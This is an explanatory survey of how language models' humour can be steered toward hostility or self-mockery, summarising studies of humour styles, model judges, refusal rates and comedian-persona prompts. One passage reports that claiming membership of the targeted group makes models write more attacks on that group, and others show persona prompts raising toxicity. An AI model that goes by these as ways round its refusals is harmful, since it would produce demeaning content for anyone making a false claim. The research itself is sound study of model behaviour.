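# Steering language models toward harsher or self-deprecating humour, and the control of tone

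## Harsh jokes, self-mocking jokes and the ways to steer them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write jokes on request. Users and developers can make those jokes crueler, at someone else's expense or the speaker's own, by giving the model instructions, showing it comments from other models, training it further, or editing its internal calculations while it writes. The same methods can set a model's tone more generally, which is the manner of a reply (warm, cold, sarcastic, playful) rather than its content.

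A speaker could joke in at least four ways about a dull premise, such as an office printer that jams ten minutes before a meeting.

- Affiliative, to bond with the people in the room: "Gather round, everyone. This is the closest our team will ever get to a campfire."
- Self-enhancing, to cope with the trouble: "At least one of us in this building knows when to take a break."
- Aggressive, at another person's expense: "Dave fixed it yesterday, and now it works as hard as Dave does."
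- Self-deprecating, at the speaker's own expense: "I have a master's degree and I have just lost an argument with a paper tray."

The target is the person, group or thing that a joke is at the expense of. It is Dave in the aggressive version, the speaker in the self-deprecating one, and hardly anyone in the other two. Hostility is how strongly the joke attacks or demeans its target. If the speaker added that the printer, unlike Dave, was once worth what the company paid for it, the target would stay the same but the hostility would rise. Self-exposure is how far speakers reveal or mock their own faults. "I touched it and it died, which is also how my marriage went" reveals much more about the speaker than a joke about losing an argument with a paper tray.

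The target of a joke need not be the listener. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the two in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They wrote 80 templates for joke requests, filled them with pairs of identities, and then swapped speaker and target. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher when a wealthy speaker mocked a poor target than when the roles were reversed. For Grok 4 the gap was 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Changing the target can therefore make some models refuse, leaving no joke to rate for hostility.

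### The four humour styles and what they measure

The four styles come from the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues published in 2003. Most earlier questionnaires rested on the assumption that a sense of humour is good for people. Martin's group wanted to separate the uses of humour that are linked to well-being from those that might harm it. Respondents rate 32 statements about themselves, eight per style, from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). A typical item for the aggressive style is "If someone makes a mistake, I will often tease them about it."

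*The German Version of the Humor Styles Questionnaire* (Ruch and Heintz, 2016) describes the questionnaire's four styles of humour. Two are benign: affiliative humour serves the speaker's relationships, and self-enhancing humour serves the speaker's own spirits. Aggressive humour builds up the speaker while harming others. Self-defeating humour improves the speaker's relations with others but harms the speaker.

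The questionnaire measures people's humour habits as they report them and was not designed to test written jokes. Ruch and Heintz observe that it captures how people judge their own uses of humour more than behaviour others could see. It is fairly reliable for people, and the International Society for Humor Studies lists internal consistencies (how closely the answers within one scale correlate) of 0.77 to 0.81. The aggressive scale tends to be the least consistent. In Ruch and Heintz's German-speaking samples, 1,101 people in all, its values ran from 0.66 to 0.73, while the other scales reached 0.80 or more. These figures do not carry over to generated text, although researchers have since applied the questionnaire to monologues that language models wrote.

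The self-defeating style is also narrower than ordinary self-deprecation. Its items describe people who let others laugh at them "more than I should" or go overboard in putting themselves down. Someone who cheerfully tells the paper-tray joke once need not agree with any of these items. Ruch and Heintz (2017), in *Experimentally Manipulating Items Informs on the (Limited) Construct and Criterion Validity*, tested how much the extra wording matters. They wrote two new versions of every item. One kept only the humour ("I let people laugh at me or make fun at my expense"), and the other removed only the humour ("I let people offend me or look down on me more than I should").

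When 187 people answered all three versions, the original self-defeating scale correlated more strongly with its humourless version (0.76) than with its humorous one (0.61). The original affiliative scale correlated more strongly with its humorous version (0.91) than with its humourless one (0.74). The stripped-down self-mockery also correlated with the original affiliative scale (0.51), while the full self-defeating scale did not. In a second study, with 261 people, the link between the self-defeating scale and poor well-being disappeared once the researchers controlled for the non-humorous wording. The harm that psychologists associate with this style seems to lie largely in the excess and the low self-regard, and much less in the joking.

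There is some evidence that audiences can distinguish self-deprecating humour, which makes light of one's faults in a self-accepting way, from self-defeating humour. In *Individual differences in the way observers perceive humour styles*, Brown, Findlay and Brinker (2019) showed 204 people clips of stand-up comedians and gave them definitions of five styles, including these two. The researchers had picked five of the clips as self-disparaging. Viewers most often called four of these self-defeating and one self-deprecating, with about half of them agreeing on each. They also credited the comedians in self-deprecating clips with higher self-esteem. However, different comedians appeared in the self-deprecating and self-defeating clips, so delivery and reputation may partly explain the results. The distinction is also less clear in the viewers' reports of their own habits, where self-deprecation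 for an audience correlated at 0.61 with the self-defeating scale, while private laughter at oneself correlated at only 0.20.

Computer scientists have mixed up the terms "self-defeating" and "self-deprecating". In *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition*, Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2024) renamed the self-defeating style "self-deprecating" and drew some of its examples from jokes that websites had tagged with that word, but they still defined the style as a bid for approval. Kim and colleagues took jokes labelled "self-deprecating" from a dataset by Kenneth and listed "self-defeating" as the matching answer choice for models. Results about "self-defeating" jokes in this literature may therefore concern healthy self-mockery.

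The border between affiliative and aggressive humour is no clearer. Brown and colleagues showed viewers three clips chosen as aggressive, but the viewers most often classed two of them as affiliative, perhaps because ridicule of distant celebrities from a stage does not sound malicious. When Kenneth and colleagues trained programs to sort jokes by style, the programs mostly mistook affiliative jokes for aggressive ones. Their human annotators also had trouble. Their agreement was about 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and for 14 of 200 texts three annotators gave three different answers. Anyone who claims to have moved a model from friendly to aggressive jokes first has to show that the raters could tell the two apart.

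### Why hostility might make a joke funnier

Few people would ask for harsh jokes if the harshness added nothing. Theories of humour differ on why an attack is funny, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may be describing different aspects of humour.

The superiority theory holds that people laugh because they suddenly feel better than someone else or than their former selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* traces the idea from Plato to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 attributed laughter to "sudden glory", often at a defect in another person. If the theory is right, a harsher joke should give more pleasure because it makes the listener feel more superior to its target. The theory can also explain why audiences enjoy a self-deprecating comedian, who lets them feel superior. It has more trouble explaining why people laugh at themselves when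 they search for their glasses and find them on their own heads. Francis Hutcheson had attacked Hobbes's account by 1750. He argued that people can laugh at an odd comparison, such as one between a reddening sunrise and a boiled lobster, without feeling superior to anyone. He also argued that a gentleman who passes beggars in his coach feels better off without being amused.

According to incongruity theory, now the dominant theory of humour in philosophy and psychology, people laugh when something violates their mental patterns and expectations. On this view, hostility matters only because insults are a good source of mismatches. Arthur Schopenhauer thought that mockery stings because it declares a gap between what the victims believed and how things really are. The joke about Dave relies on such a gap, between a man who fixes printers and a man who does not do much. In *Are aggressive cartoons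 really funnier?*, Stieger and Formann tried to replicate an older finding that aggressive cartoons amuse people more. Their 106 participants found the aggressive cartoons no funnier than the others but rated their punch lines as cleverer. If harsh jokes also tend to be better constructed, comparing them with mild ones can make an effect of good construction look like an effect of hostility.

In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed the benign-violation theory, which holds that people are amused when they see something as a violation of how the world ought to be and, at the same time, as benign. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the norm it breaks, or because it feels remote. In one experiment, students read about a man's sexual misconduct with a kitten; 61% were amused when the kitten purred and 28% when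 it whined, though nearly everyone was disgusted in both cases. In another, a church that raffled off an SUV amused 92% of people who never went to church and 62% of churchgoers. The samples were small (36 and 39 people), and the differences only just reached statistical significance. Still, the theory predicts that steering a model toward more hostility should make its jokes funnier only until they stop seeming harmless, and that this point will differ between audiences. The theory also explains why self-deprecation can be funny, since speakers who mock themselves have given permission for the attack. That permission may no longer make the joke seem benign once the self-mockery starts to sound like real distress.

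### Whose faults a model can mock

When a person tells a self-deprecating joke, it is usually clear whose faults the joke is about, but when a language model tells one, there is some doubt. Asked for a self-deprecating stand-up routine, a model may well write in the voice of an invented narrator, such as a divorced accountant with a bad knee. The routine is then first-person fiction, and however much the narrator confesses, it doesn't expose the faults of the model or of any real person.

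The "self" can also be the helpful assistant character that developers train a model to present in conversation. "I apologise so often that I should charge by the sorry" mocks that character's manners. Steering the model toward such jokes could affect more than the humour, because the user keeps talking to the same character, and repeated self-mockery may change how much the user trusts its next answer.

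The joke may instead refer to the software's real faults: "I can cite you a court case so convincing that only the court has never heard of it." Language models do sometimes invent legal citations, so a reader can check this joke against the facts, unlike the one about the accountant's knee. It may also warn the reader about the fault. By the same reasoning, a model that jokes about a weakness it does not have misinforms its user.

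Experimenters seldom separate these three cases, and they have studied aggressive jokes by models far more than self-deprecating ones. The questionnaire's definition of self-defeating humour doesn't fit any of them well, because it depends on a motive (winning approval, hiding bad feelings) that nobody can determine from the text of a joke.

### Ways to steer a joke

The simplest methods change only the text the model reads. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's messages, such as "Answer drily and tease the user a little." The developer can rewrite it in a minute.

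A persona prompt instructs the model to speak as a given character or person, such as a veteran insult comic. It is less precise than a request for more hostility, because it also brings in the character's vocabulary, opinions and favourite targets.

In multi-agent feedback, one copy of a model writes a joke while other copies play critics or an audience, and their comments go into the writer's next prompt. If the simulated audience rewards cruelty, the jokes can become crueler over several rounds, even if no human asks for harsher ones.

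Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers, such as a thousand questions with sarcastic replies, and adjust the weights to make similar replies more probable. The examples show the model what to write, but not which nearly right replies to avoid.

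Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked, to shift the model toward the preferred kind. If the preferred reply differs from the other only in being more hostile, the model learns to be more hostile. In practice, the more hostile joke may also be shorter or cleverer, and the model will learn those traits too.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on replies it writes itself. A scorer gives each reply a number, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer can be a person, a program or a model judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs). If it gives cruel replies high scores for wit, the model will write cruel replies more often.

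Activation steering changes a model's writing without changing its prompt or weights. As the model writes, it represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers add a vector, another list of numbers, to these activations to push the writing toward a trait, and they can make the push stronger or weaker. One common way to find the vector is to average the activations over replies that show the trait and subtract the average over replies that do not. Researchers call a vector for a character trait a persona vector.

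Suppose a developer has used one of these methods to build a sarcastic host for a party game. To check whether the requested tone appears, raters can compare jokes from before and after steering for target, hostility and self-exposure. They may find that the model has become ruder but not funnier. Checking whether the tone stays where the developer requested it requires long conversations and changes of subject, because the sarcasm might fade after twenty turns or persist when a player mentions a death in the family. Steering can also have side effects, which are changes in behaviour that it was not meant to cause, such as more factual errors or a new readiness to agree with whatever the user says. Raters who look only at the jokes would not notice if the host also began to give worse medical advice.

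## How people and models rate aggressive and self-deprecating jokes

A developer who steers a model toward aggressive jokes needs a person or a program to label the aggressive ones. Two labellers can read the same jokes and disagree about whether the steering worked. A labeller who counts even puns as insults will conclude that the model was hostile from the start, while one who takes insults as banter will conclude that the steering failed.

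### One joke, four styles

The 2024 dataset by Kenneth and colleagues contains 1,463 texts, most of them jokes in one of the four styles. For 983 of the jokes, the researchers based the style label on the website's heading or tag. They labelled jokes tagged "Insult" as aggressive, those from pages about friendship or the classroom as affiliative, and those from pages about self-love as self-enhancing. A cruel joke on a page of classroom humour would therefore count as affiliative. The researchers also note that most of the websites supplied only one style, so a program trained on these labels could score well by recognising a website's way of writing without recognising hostility.

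To reduce it, they had six PhD candidates label 200 more texts, with three reading each one. For the 14 texts that all three labelled differently, they also asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and HuggingChat) and took the most common label among the three people and four chatbots. They printed ten of these cases. In eight of them, including "Biology grows on you", exactly one of the three people had called the joke aggressive.

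Another joke was "Insanity is hereditary, - You get it from your children." One annotator thought it belittled parents and called it aggressive. A second thought the speaker was playfully coping with family life and called it self-enhancing, as did Claude. ChatGPT, Copilot and the third annotator called it affiliative because parents could laugh at it together, and HuggingChat called it self-deprecating. The labels covered all four humour styles, mainly because the labellers disagreed about whether the joke had a target and who it was.

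The label "affiliative" won the vote on this joke with three votes out of seven. However, ChatGPT and Copilot gave identical labels to all ten printed jokes, and Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so their votes were hardly independent. Without one of those two votes, the result would have been a tie.

Chatbots can also agree on a label when people do not. All four labelled "If all else fails, lower your standards" as self-deprecating, while the three people chose affiliative, self-deprecating and neutral. This joke is among the hardest cases in the set, and on most texts at least two of the three people agreed. But a panel of model judges may make a joke's label look more certain than a panel of people would. Automatic toxicity classifiers and model judges can also disagree with each other, and agreement on one-liners may not carry over to whole monologues.

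### Five models as listeners

Kim and colleagues used jokes from this dataset to study how language models expect listeners to react to each style. Two annotators first removed every joke that referred to a social identity, which left 100 jokes per style. The reaction test used 20 per style. The researchers kept the original style labels, including any mistakes. The dataset's aggressive jokes include "Act your age, not your shoe size", and its self-deprecating ones include "I don't have a nervous system. I am a nervous system!"

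In the test, a model plays a character who has just heard a joke from another character, and it writes the listener's reply. Each character has ten attributes. The speaker might be a young, rich, white American man and the listener an old, poor, blind Mexican woman, or the other way round. They may be friends, a boss and a subordinate (with either one telling the joke), or people with no stated relationship. GPT-4o then scores how well the listener took the joke, from 1 (complete rejection) to 5 (a fully positive reaction).

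The five models date from 2024 and 2025. Each wrote 640 replies, but the researchers excluded 16 of DeepSeek's because they were refusals. The average acceptance scores were as follows.

| Model playing the listener | Affiliative | Self-enhancing | Self-deprecating | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5–4.7 | 4.2–4.4 |

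For every model, aggressive jokes scored lowest and self-deprecating jokes second lowest. The models differed much more in their overall scores. Claude's listeners responded less well to friendly jokes (3.0) than any other model's listeners did to aggressive ones (3.6 or more). Claude's score of 1.8 for aggressive jokes is therefore weak evidence about hostility unless it is compared with Claude's scores for the other styles. The drop from friendly to aggressive jokes was 1.2 points for Claude, 0.8 for DeepSeek and about half a point for the other three.

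These numbers are GPT-4o's scores for characters that the models wrote, not the models' own opinions of the jokes, and a low score can have more than one cause. In a published example for a different joke, the model steps out of character and declines to take part. GPT-4o gives this reply a 1 for acceptance, as if the listener had hated the joke. If Claude 3.5 Haiku often did the same, its 2.7 for self-deprecating jokes may partly reflect reluctance to play a character defined by race, disability and poverty. That reluctance concerns role-play and would tell a developer little about self-mockery.

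Three people checked GPT-4o's scoring on 400 replies to ten other jokes. GPT-4o matched the human score exactly only 45% of the time, but it was seldom far off. Its agreement with the human scores was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that penalises large differences more than small ones. The scores are therefore usable for comparing broad groups of replies. The check does not show how people would have taken the 80 jokes in the table, because the checkers rated only the models' replies to jokes.

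### The same words from a different speaker

In another test, Kim and colleagues used the 400 jokes that mentioned no identity and changed only who told each joke to whom. The models received a sentence in which one person tells another a joke, then classified the speaker's humour style and labelled the intent as benign, malicious or uncertain.

The models called jokes self-defeating 27.5% of the time when a poor speaker told them to a wealthy listener, and 14.4% of the time when the roles were reversed for the same jokes. They also gave this label to fat speakers' jokes more often than to skinny speakers' jokes (29.9% against 20.5%). They labelled jokes aggressive 37.3% of the time when an able-bodied speaker told them to a physically disabled listener, and 19.8% of the time when the disabled person was the speaker.

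These results matter to researchers who use a model judge to measure steering. Persona prompts often give the speaker an age, job or background. If the judge's input includes that description, its ratings of self-deprecation or hostility may rise even though the jokes have not changed. Researchers can guard against this by leaving the persona out of the judge's input, or by having the judge score the same jokes under several personas.

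People also take the speaker into account, often with good reason. A remark about money can mean something different coming from a landlord than from a tenant. Kim and colleagues accept this and do not ask models to treat every pairing of speaker and listener alike, but they criticise the models for rarely choosing "uncertain" when they had almost no information. Identities unrelated to the joke also affected the models' judgments. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models judged the intent malicious 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when a Black speaker told it to a White listener.

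The speaker and target also affect whether a model will write a joke at all. The pattern seen with the wealthy speaker and poor target holds for many of the 33 identities in the study. On average, Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini refused 71% of requests for jokes by an American speaker about a Chinese target, and 41% when the roles were reversed. They refused 52% of requests for jokes by a software engineer about a janitor, and 22% when the roles were reversed. The researchers compare this to comedians' distinction between punching up, at people with more power, and punching down, at people with less.

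GPT-4o also refused in different ways depending on the races of the speaker and the target. When it refused a White speaker's request for a joke about a Black target, 62.7% of the refusals were outright. When the races were reversed, only 25% were outright, and in nearly half it offered a different joke instead. A substitute joke can also change the target. In an example from the researchers' scoring guide, a man asks for a joke about women drivers and receives one about a man too stubborn to follow his GPS, which is closer to a self-deprecating joke than to the aggressive one he requested.

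### Jokes about one's own group

Kim and colleagues studied jokes that people make about their own group by comparing requests that named a speaker from the target's group with requests that named no speaker. Models usually refused much less often when the request named such a speaker. For fat people joking about fat people, the refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek. For blind people joking about blind people, it fell by 41 points for Claude. Grok 4's rate changed little for most groups, although it fell by 19 points for Black speakers.

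The allowance also extended to powerful groups. Claude's refusals fell by 36 points when White speakers joked about White people and by 23 points when the wealthy joked about the wealthy. A rule against punching down would not explain this, since the speaker and target have the same standing. The models seem to have also applied a second rule that people may joke about their own group.

That rule helps blind comedians who mention their blindness when asking for material about it. It also helps anyone who falsely claims to be blind, because the model receives only the prompt. Half of the 80 request templates used plainly malicious wording, such as "mocks" or "attacks", to ask for jokes. When the model refused fewer of those requests, it wrote more attacks on the group for users who said they belonged to it.

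A joke about one's own group is not necessarily self-deprecating. A lawyer who jokes that lawyers are liars may mean all the other lawyers, in which case the joke targets them and exposes almost nothing about the speaker. These results show that models are more willing to help with jokes about a speaker's own group, but the study did not test how willingly they write about the speaker's own faults.

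### An AI comedian that jokes about being an AI

In the studies so far, the speaker was always an imagined human, but Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built a comedian that jokes about being an AI. They first interviewed five people with comedy experience, one of whom suggested using "all the annoying or bad stuff people say about AI" as material. The researchers then prompted a GPT-4 model to introduce itself as an AI, be self-deprecating "to elevate the audience", and aim its other jokes at technology elites.

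In one of the resulting jokes, a job interviewer asks the comedian for its greatest weakness, and it answers that it cannot stop predicting the next word in a sentence. In another, three Roombas have ghosted it. The first joke is based on how language models work, while the second is about the life of an invented machine character. The routine mixes both kinds of self-mockery, so the audience's ratings do not show which worked better.

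The 32 participants were English speakers aged 19 to 31, most of them Asian, and 25 had watched stand-up before. Each watched two comedy sets, each lasting 7 to 12 minutes, in random order. One set used the machine-identity prompt, and the other used a plain instruction to host a talk show with jokes. A cartoon robot with a synthetic voice delivered both. Participants rated the comedian's humour at 4.89 out of 7 with the machine-identity prompt and 3.72 without it. They also rated it warmer (4.36 against 3.41) but less emotionally stable (3.86 against 4.32). Ratings of its competence and likeability did not clearly differ.

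The statistical evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The researchers ran 15 tests, found eight significant results, and corrected for multiple testing across only those eight. Correcting across all 15 would have left no p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in humour may well be real, but a sample of 32 does not establish it firmly.

The longer prompt also changed much more than the comedian's identity. Unlike the plain prompt, it included instructions to use a build-up and a twist before each punchline, to use irony and exaggeration, and to pause after jokes. Several viewers complained that the plain version rushed its jokes. Some participants also said they reacted because a display showed how many others had laughed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the result to machine identity alone. A third version with the same joke structure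 and pauses but no self-mockery would have helped.

The comments after the show are more informative about when self-mockery stops working. One viewer liked that the comedian was "sort of acknowledging its own flaws". But when the comedian kept returning to how people overuse and mistreat it, another viewer called this "just complaining". The lower rating for emotional stability may have a similar cause, since a comedian who dwells on its crashes and bad treatment can sound fragile. The researchers' explanation is instead that jokes about machines are harder to relate to emotionally.

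The prompt asked for self-deprecation and warned against attacking people, but some of the routine was not self-deprecating. In one joke, a user comes to the AI in tears because a boyfriend will not text back, and the comedian asks whether they have tried rebooting him. The joke is partly at the expense of a user in distress, and one participant said that jokes like this would make it hard to trust an AI with vulnerable people.

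### Self-mocking pupils and rude advisers

Most people who use a chatbot, unlike a comedy audience, are not there for jokes. In *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?*, Ceha, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied people teaching a chatbot called Sigma. One version of Sigma joked in an affiliative style, one mocked itself, and one did not joke. Some of those who taught the self-mocking version took its jokes personally, and one said that its self-deprecation "made me feel like I wasn't doing a good job."

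A pupil's failings reflect on the teacher, so a pupil's self-deprecating joke can also hurt the teacher. Similarly, a user whose assistant jokes about its bad answers may feel that they asked the wrong question. Among people who taught the self-mocking Sigma, those who reported more self-enhancing humour in their own lives felt significantly worse at teaching. Those with a more self-defeating style tended to feel better at it, but this result narrowly missed significance. Both results come from a small group.

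There is even less evidence on chatbots that are harsh to the user. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, one chatbot challenged people's decisions about matters such as spending, eating or voting. Some participants called it "snarky", "crass" or "rude", and one felt shamed and expected to be too upset to eat. Another found it "more like a comedic routine than anything" and therefore unconvincing, though hearing the harshness as comedy seems to have kept this person from taking offence.

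These people had not asked for a harsh chatbot. Someone who requests a roast has consented to the attack, so benign-violation theory predicts that they will receive it better. Controlled experiments on requested insults appear scarce, and some work on funny chatbots avoids hostility altogether. For example, *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested only affiliative humour, which increased physical activity over ten days.

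### Liking a joke and writing one

These ratings measure how a real or simulated listener takes an existing joke. Developers can use them to predict whether an audience will tire of self-mockery, or whether a joke will sound crueler from one speaker than from another. The ratings are a poor guide to what a model will write on request. GPT-4o's simulated listeners rated aggressive jokes above 4 out of 5, yet GPT-4o refused at least 58% of requests for a wealthy speaker's jokes about a poor target. The two sets of jokes differed, since the listeners heard none about social groups, but a model can rate hostile jokes highly in one setting and refuse to write them in another. Researchers have to request jokes from a model and compare the results to find out how far instructions can change what it writes.

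## Prompting experiments: what instructions and comedian personas change

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, had six language models finish 10,000 jokes, once with a plain request for a funny ending and again with instructions to imitate 50 famous comedians. They measured how often the finished jokes were toxic or relied on a social stereotype, and whether the harsher ones scored as funnier. They did not record whom each joke targeted or how much the speaker mocked himself, so the results are relevant to hostility but hardly at all to self-exposure.

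### Harmless setups and 50 comedians

The jokes came from a collection of more than 540,000 posted on Reddit. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, picked out those that relied on a stereotype. The researchers then removed the punchlines and discarded any setup that the classifier still flagged. The remaining setups looked harmless, so a stereotype in the finished joke had to come from the model. But the researchers deliberately chose setups that had originally led to stereotyped punchlines, to give the models an opportunity to complete them with a stereotype. The rates below therefore apply to risky premises and are probably higher than an ordinary user would see.

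The plain prompt asked for a completion of under 50 words, "making the whole thing funny". The persona prompt also told the model to "speak exactly like" a named comedian and copy their style and vocabulary. The 50 names came from a database of globally famous people. They include Don Rickles, who insulted his audiences; Rodney Dangerfield, whose act was largely about how little respect he got; the mild Bob Newhart; and Harpo Marx, who never spoke on screen. With five completions for each combination of setup, model and comedian, there were about 15 million jokes in total.

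The researchers measured harm in two ways. They labelled each joke using classifiers trained on examples of stereotypes and hate speech, and they had a model judge rate it on a three-step scale, such as not toxic, mildly toxic or severely toxic. The table gives the percentage of toxic jokes under each measure. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Classifier, plain prompt | Classifier, persona | Model judge, plain prompt | Model judge, persona |
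|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 69.8 | 70.6 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 69.4 | 71.1 | 44.2 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 70.6 | 78.7 | 33.4 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 75.9 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.8 | 78.4 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.9 | 80.1 | 28.5 | 41.0 |
| Average | 70.9 | 75.8 | 34.6 | 39.3 |

The personas raised toxicity for all six models on both measures, by just under five points on average, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size for any one model is uncertain. The classifier measured about twice as much toxicity as the judge, and the two ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. With the plain prompt, Mistral Small was the most toxic model by classifier and the least toxic by judge. The two measures also differed on which models the personas had changed. Llama's toxicity rose by almost six points by classifier and by less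 than one by judge, while the reverse was true for the smallest OLMo model. Mistral Small alone accounts for nearly half of the average rise in the judge's scores.

The evidence on stereotypes is weaker. By the classifier's labels, the average rose from 54.9% to 59.1%. By the judge's labels, it rose only from 57.8% to 58.7%, and two of the six models used slightly fewer stereotypes with a comedian persona than without one.

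These averages also pool all 50 comedians. If the Rickles prompt made jokes much crueler and the Newhart prompt made them kinder, the pooled figure could look the same as a small rise for everyone. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may come from comedians known for edgy material. The first hypothesis in the October 2025 preprint of *Engagement Undermines Safety* was that personas would raise both kinds of harm. The 2026 version dropped that hypothesis but kept the same figures. The design yields about 300,000 jokes for each comedian, enough to compare Rickles with Newhart and see whether a persona prompt can control the level of hostility or only raise it slightly.

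Dangerfield's jokes would be just as useful for studying self-deprecation, but someone would have to label each joke's target as well as score its toxicity. A joke in which he calls himself ugly might well get the same toxicity score as one in which he calls his wife ugly.

### Harsher endings and higher scores

To measure funniness, the researchers trained a program to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on Reddit. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the real votes on jokes not used in training. For each setup, they kept the highest-scoring of the five completions, as a developer who cared only about funniness would do. The average score of the selected completions was 0.834 for jokes without a stereotype, 0.869 for subtly stereotyped ones and 0.891 for strongly stereotyped ones. It rose similarly with toxicity, from 0.844 to 0.863 to 0.900.

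The model judge also rated 62% of the non-toxic jokes "hilarious", compared with 91% of the mildly toxic and 83% of the severely toxic ones. But the overall correlation between its toxicity and humour ratings was only 0.21, and for stereotypes and humour it was 0.10.

The higher score for stereotyped endings may reflect better setups rather than the stereotype itself. Dogra and colleagues suggest that the stereotype causes it, because the models wrote several endings for each setup, which should cancel out differences in setup quality. But they kept only the winning ending for each setup, so their averages compare different setups instead of stereotyped and unstereotyped endings of the same one.

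The scoring program may also have favoured stereotyped endings because they resembled jokes in its training data, whether or not they were funny. It was trained on 80% of the Reddit collection that supplied the setups, which probably included most of the original jokes with their stereotyped punchlines.

Not all types of stereotype were linked to higher scores. For OLMo-2 13B, jokes with gender stereotypes had the highest average score (0.780), but those with racial stereotypes had the lowest (0.612), below jokes that mentioned no social group (0.669). A developer who selects jokes with such a scorer may end up with more of some kinds of insult and fewer of others.

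Mistral Small's scores fit the rise and fall that benign-violation theory predicts, with mildly toxic jokes at 1.014 and severely toxic ones at 0.879. For the other five models, the severely toxic jokes scored highest. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the scores are a program's predictions of Reddit votes and involved no listeners who could find a joke harmful.

### How predictable is a stereotyped punchline?

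Dogra and colleagues also looked at the jokes through incongruity theory, using the models' own probabilities to estimate how expected each punchline was. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let pᵢ(v) be the probability of token v at position i, given the setup and the punchline so far. Let yᵢ be the token that actually appears there, and n the number of tokens in the punchline. The two measures are then:

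Uncertainty (average entropy): U = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

Surprisal: S = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Entropy measures how many options were open for the next word, while surprisal measures how unlikely the chosen word was. Suppose the model gives "bar" a probability of 0.5 and two other words 0.25 each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.04 whichever word comes next. The surprisal is 0.69 if the next word is "bar" and 1.39 if it is one of the others.

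Average entropy rose from 2.74 for jokes without a stereotype to 2.93 for strongly stereotyped ones. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from about 15 equally likely tokens to about 19. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign that stereotypes widen the range of endings a model is likely to produce.

The researchers had expected stereotyped punchlines to have higher surprisal too, because safety training should make such words less likely. Surprisal rose from 2.65 to 2.75 for Llama and the two Mistral models, but fell from 2.83 to 2.76 for the OLMo models. The researchers took this fall as evidence that stereotypes are built into what these models have learned about jokes.

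The fall in surprisal is small, equivalent to the typical token's probability rising from about 5.9% to 6.3%. It also varies within the OLMo family. Surprisal dropped from 2.85 to 2.70 in the largest model but barely changed in the middle one (2.65 and 2.66). The researchers note that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of text, so tying the effect to humour would require similar tests on writing other than jokes. Toxicity followed a different pattern. Mildly toxic punchlines were the most surprising (3.19), followed by severely toxic (2.81) and non-toxic ones (2.63).

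### Satirical headlines and human readers

In all the results so far, programs rated the output of other programs. To compare with human judgments, Dogra and colleagues used satirical headlines that Horvitz and colleagues published in 2024. Three models (ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct) had rewritten serious news headlines as satire, and human readers had marked which results were funny. A Llama model then judged the headlines for stereotypes and toxicity.

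The rewriting raised the share of headlines containing stereotypes from 8.5% to 18.3% for ChatGPT-3.5, from 8.5% to 13.8% for GPT-4 and from 9.1% to 18.2% for Mistral-Instruct. For all three models, stereotypes were more common in the headlines that people found funny than in those they did not. The gap was widest for GPT-4, where 20.5% of the funny headlines contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of the others.

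However, these percentages are based on only 82, 94 and 99 headlines. In total, 25 of the 117 funny headlines contained a stereotype, as did 21 of the 158 unfunny ones. A simple test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The share of headlines that counted as toxic was nearly the same in both groups, at about 85% of the funny ones and 84% of the unfunny ones.

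The judge also labelled about 82% of the original headlines, which were ordinary serious news, as toxic. It seems to have reacted to grim subjects such as crime and war as well as to hostile language. If the judge in the main experiment did something similar, some of the jokes it labelled toxic were merely about unpleasant subjects.

### What happened when the models were told not to offend

In the same study, the researchers briefly tested steering in the other direction by replacing the plain request with "Complete the joke without being offensive". They reported results for two models. The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% in OLMo-2 13B and from 60.9% to 43.9% in an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. Toxicity hardly changed, going from 48.2% to 46.3% in OLMo and from 27.1% to 26.1% in Mistral.

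One sentence in a prompt therefore reduced stereotypes by 9 and 17 points, more than the comedian personas had added on average by either measure. Dogra and colleagues stress the stereotypes that remained, arguing that for many setups the models have no likely ending that is both funny and non-toxic, and that harmful humour is partly built in.

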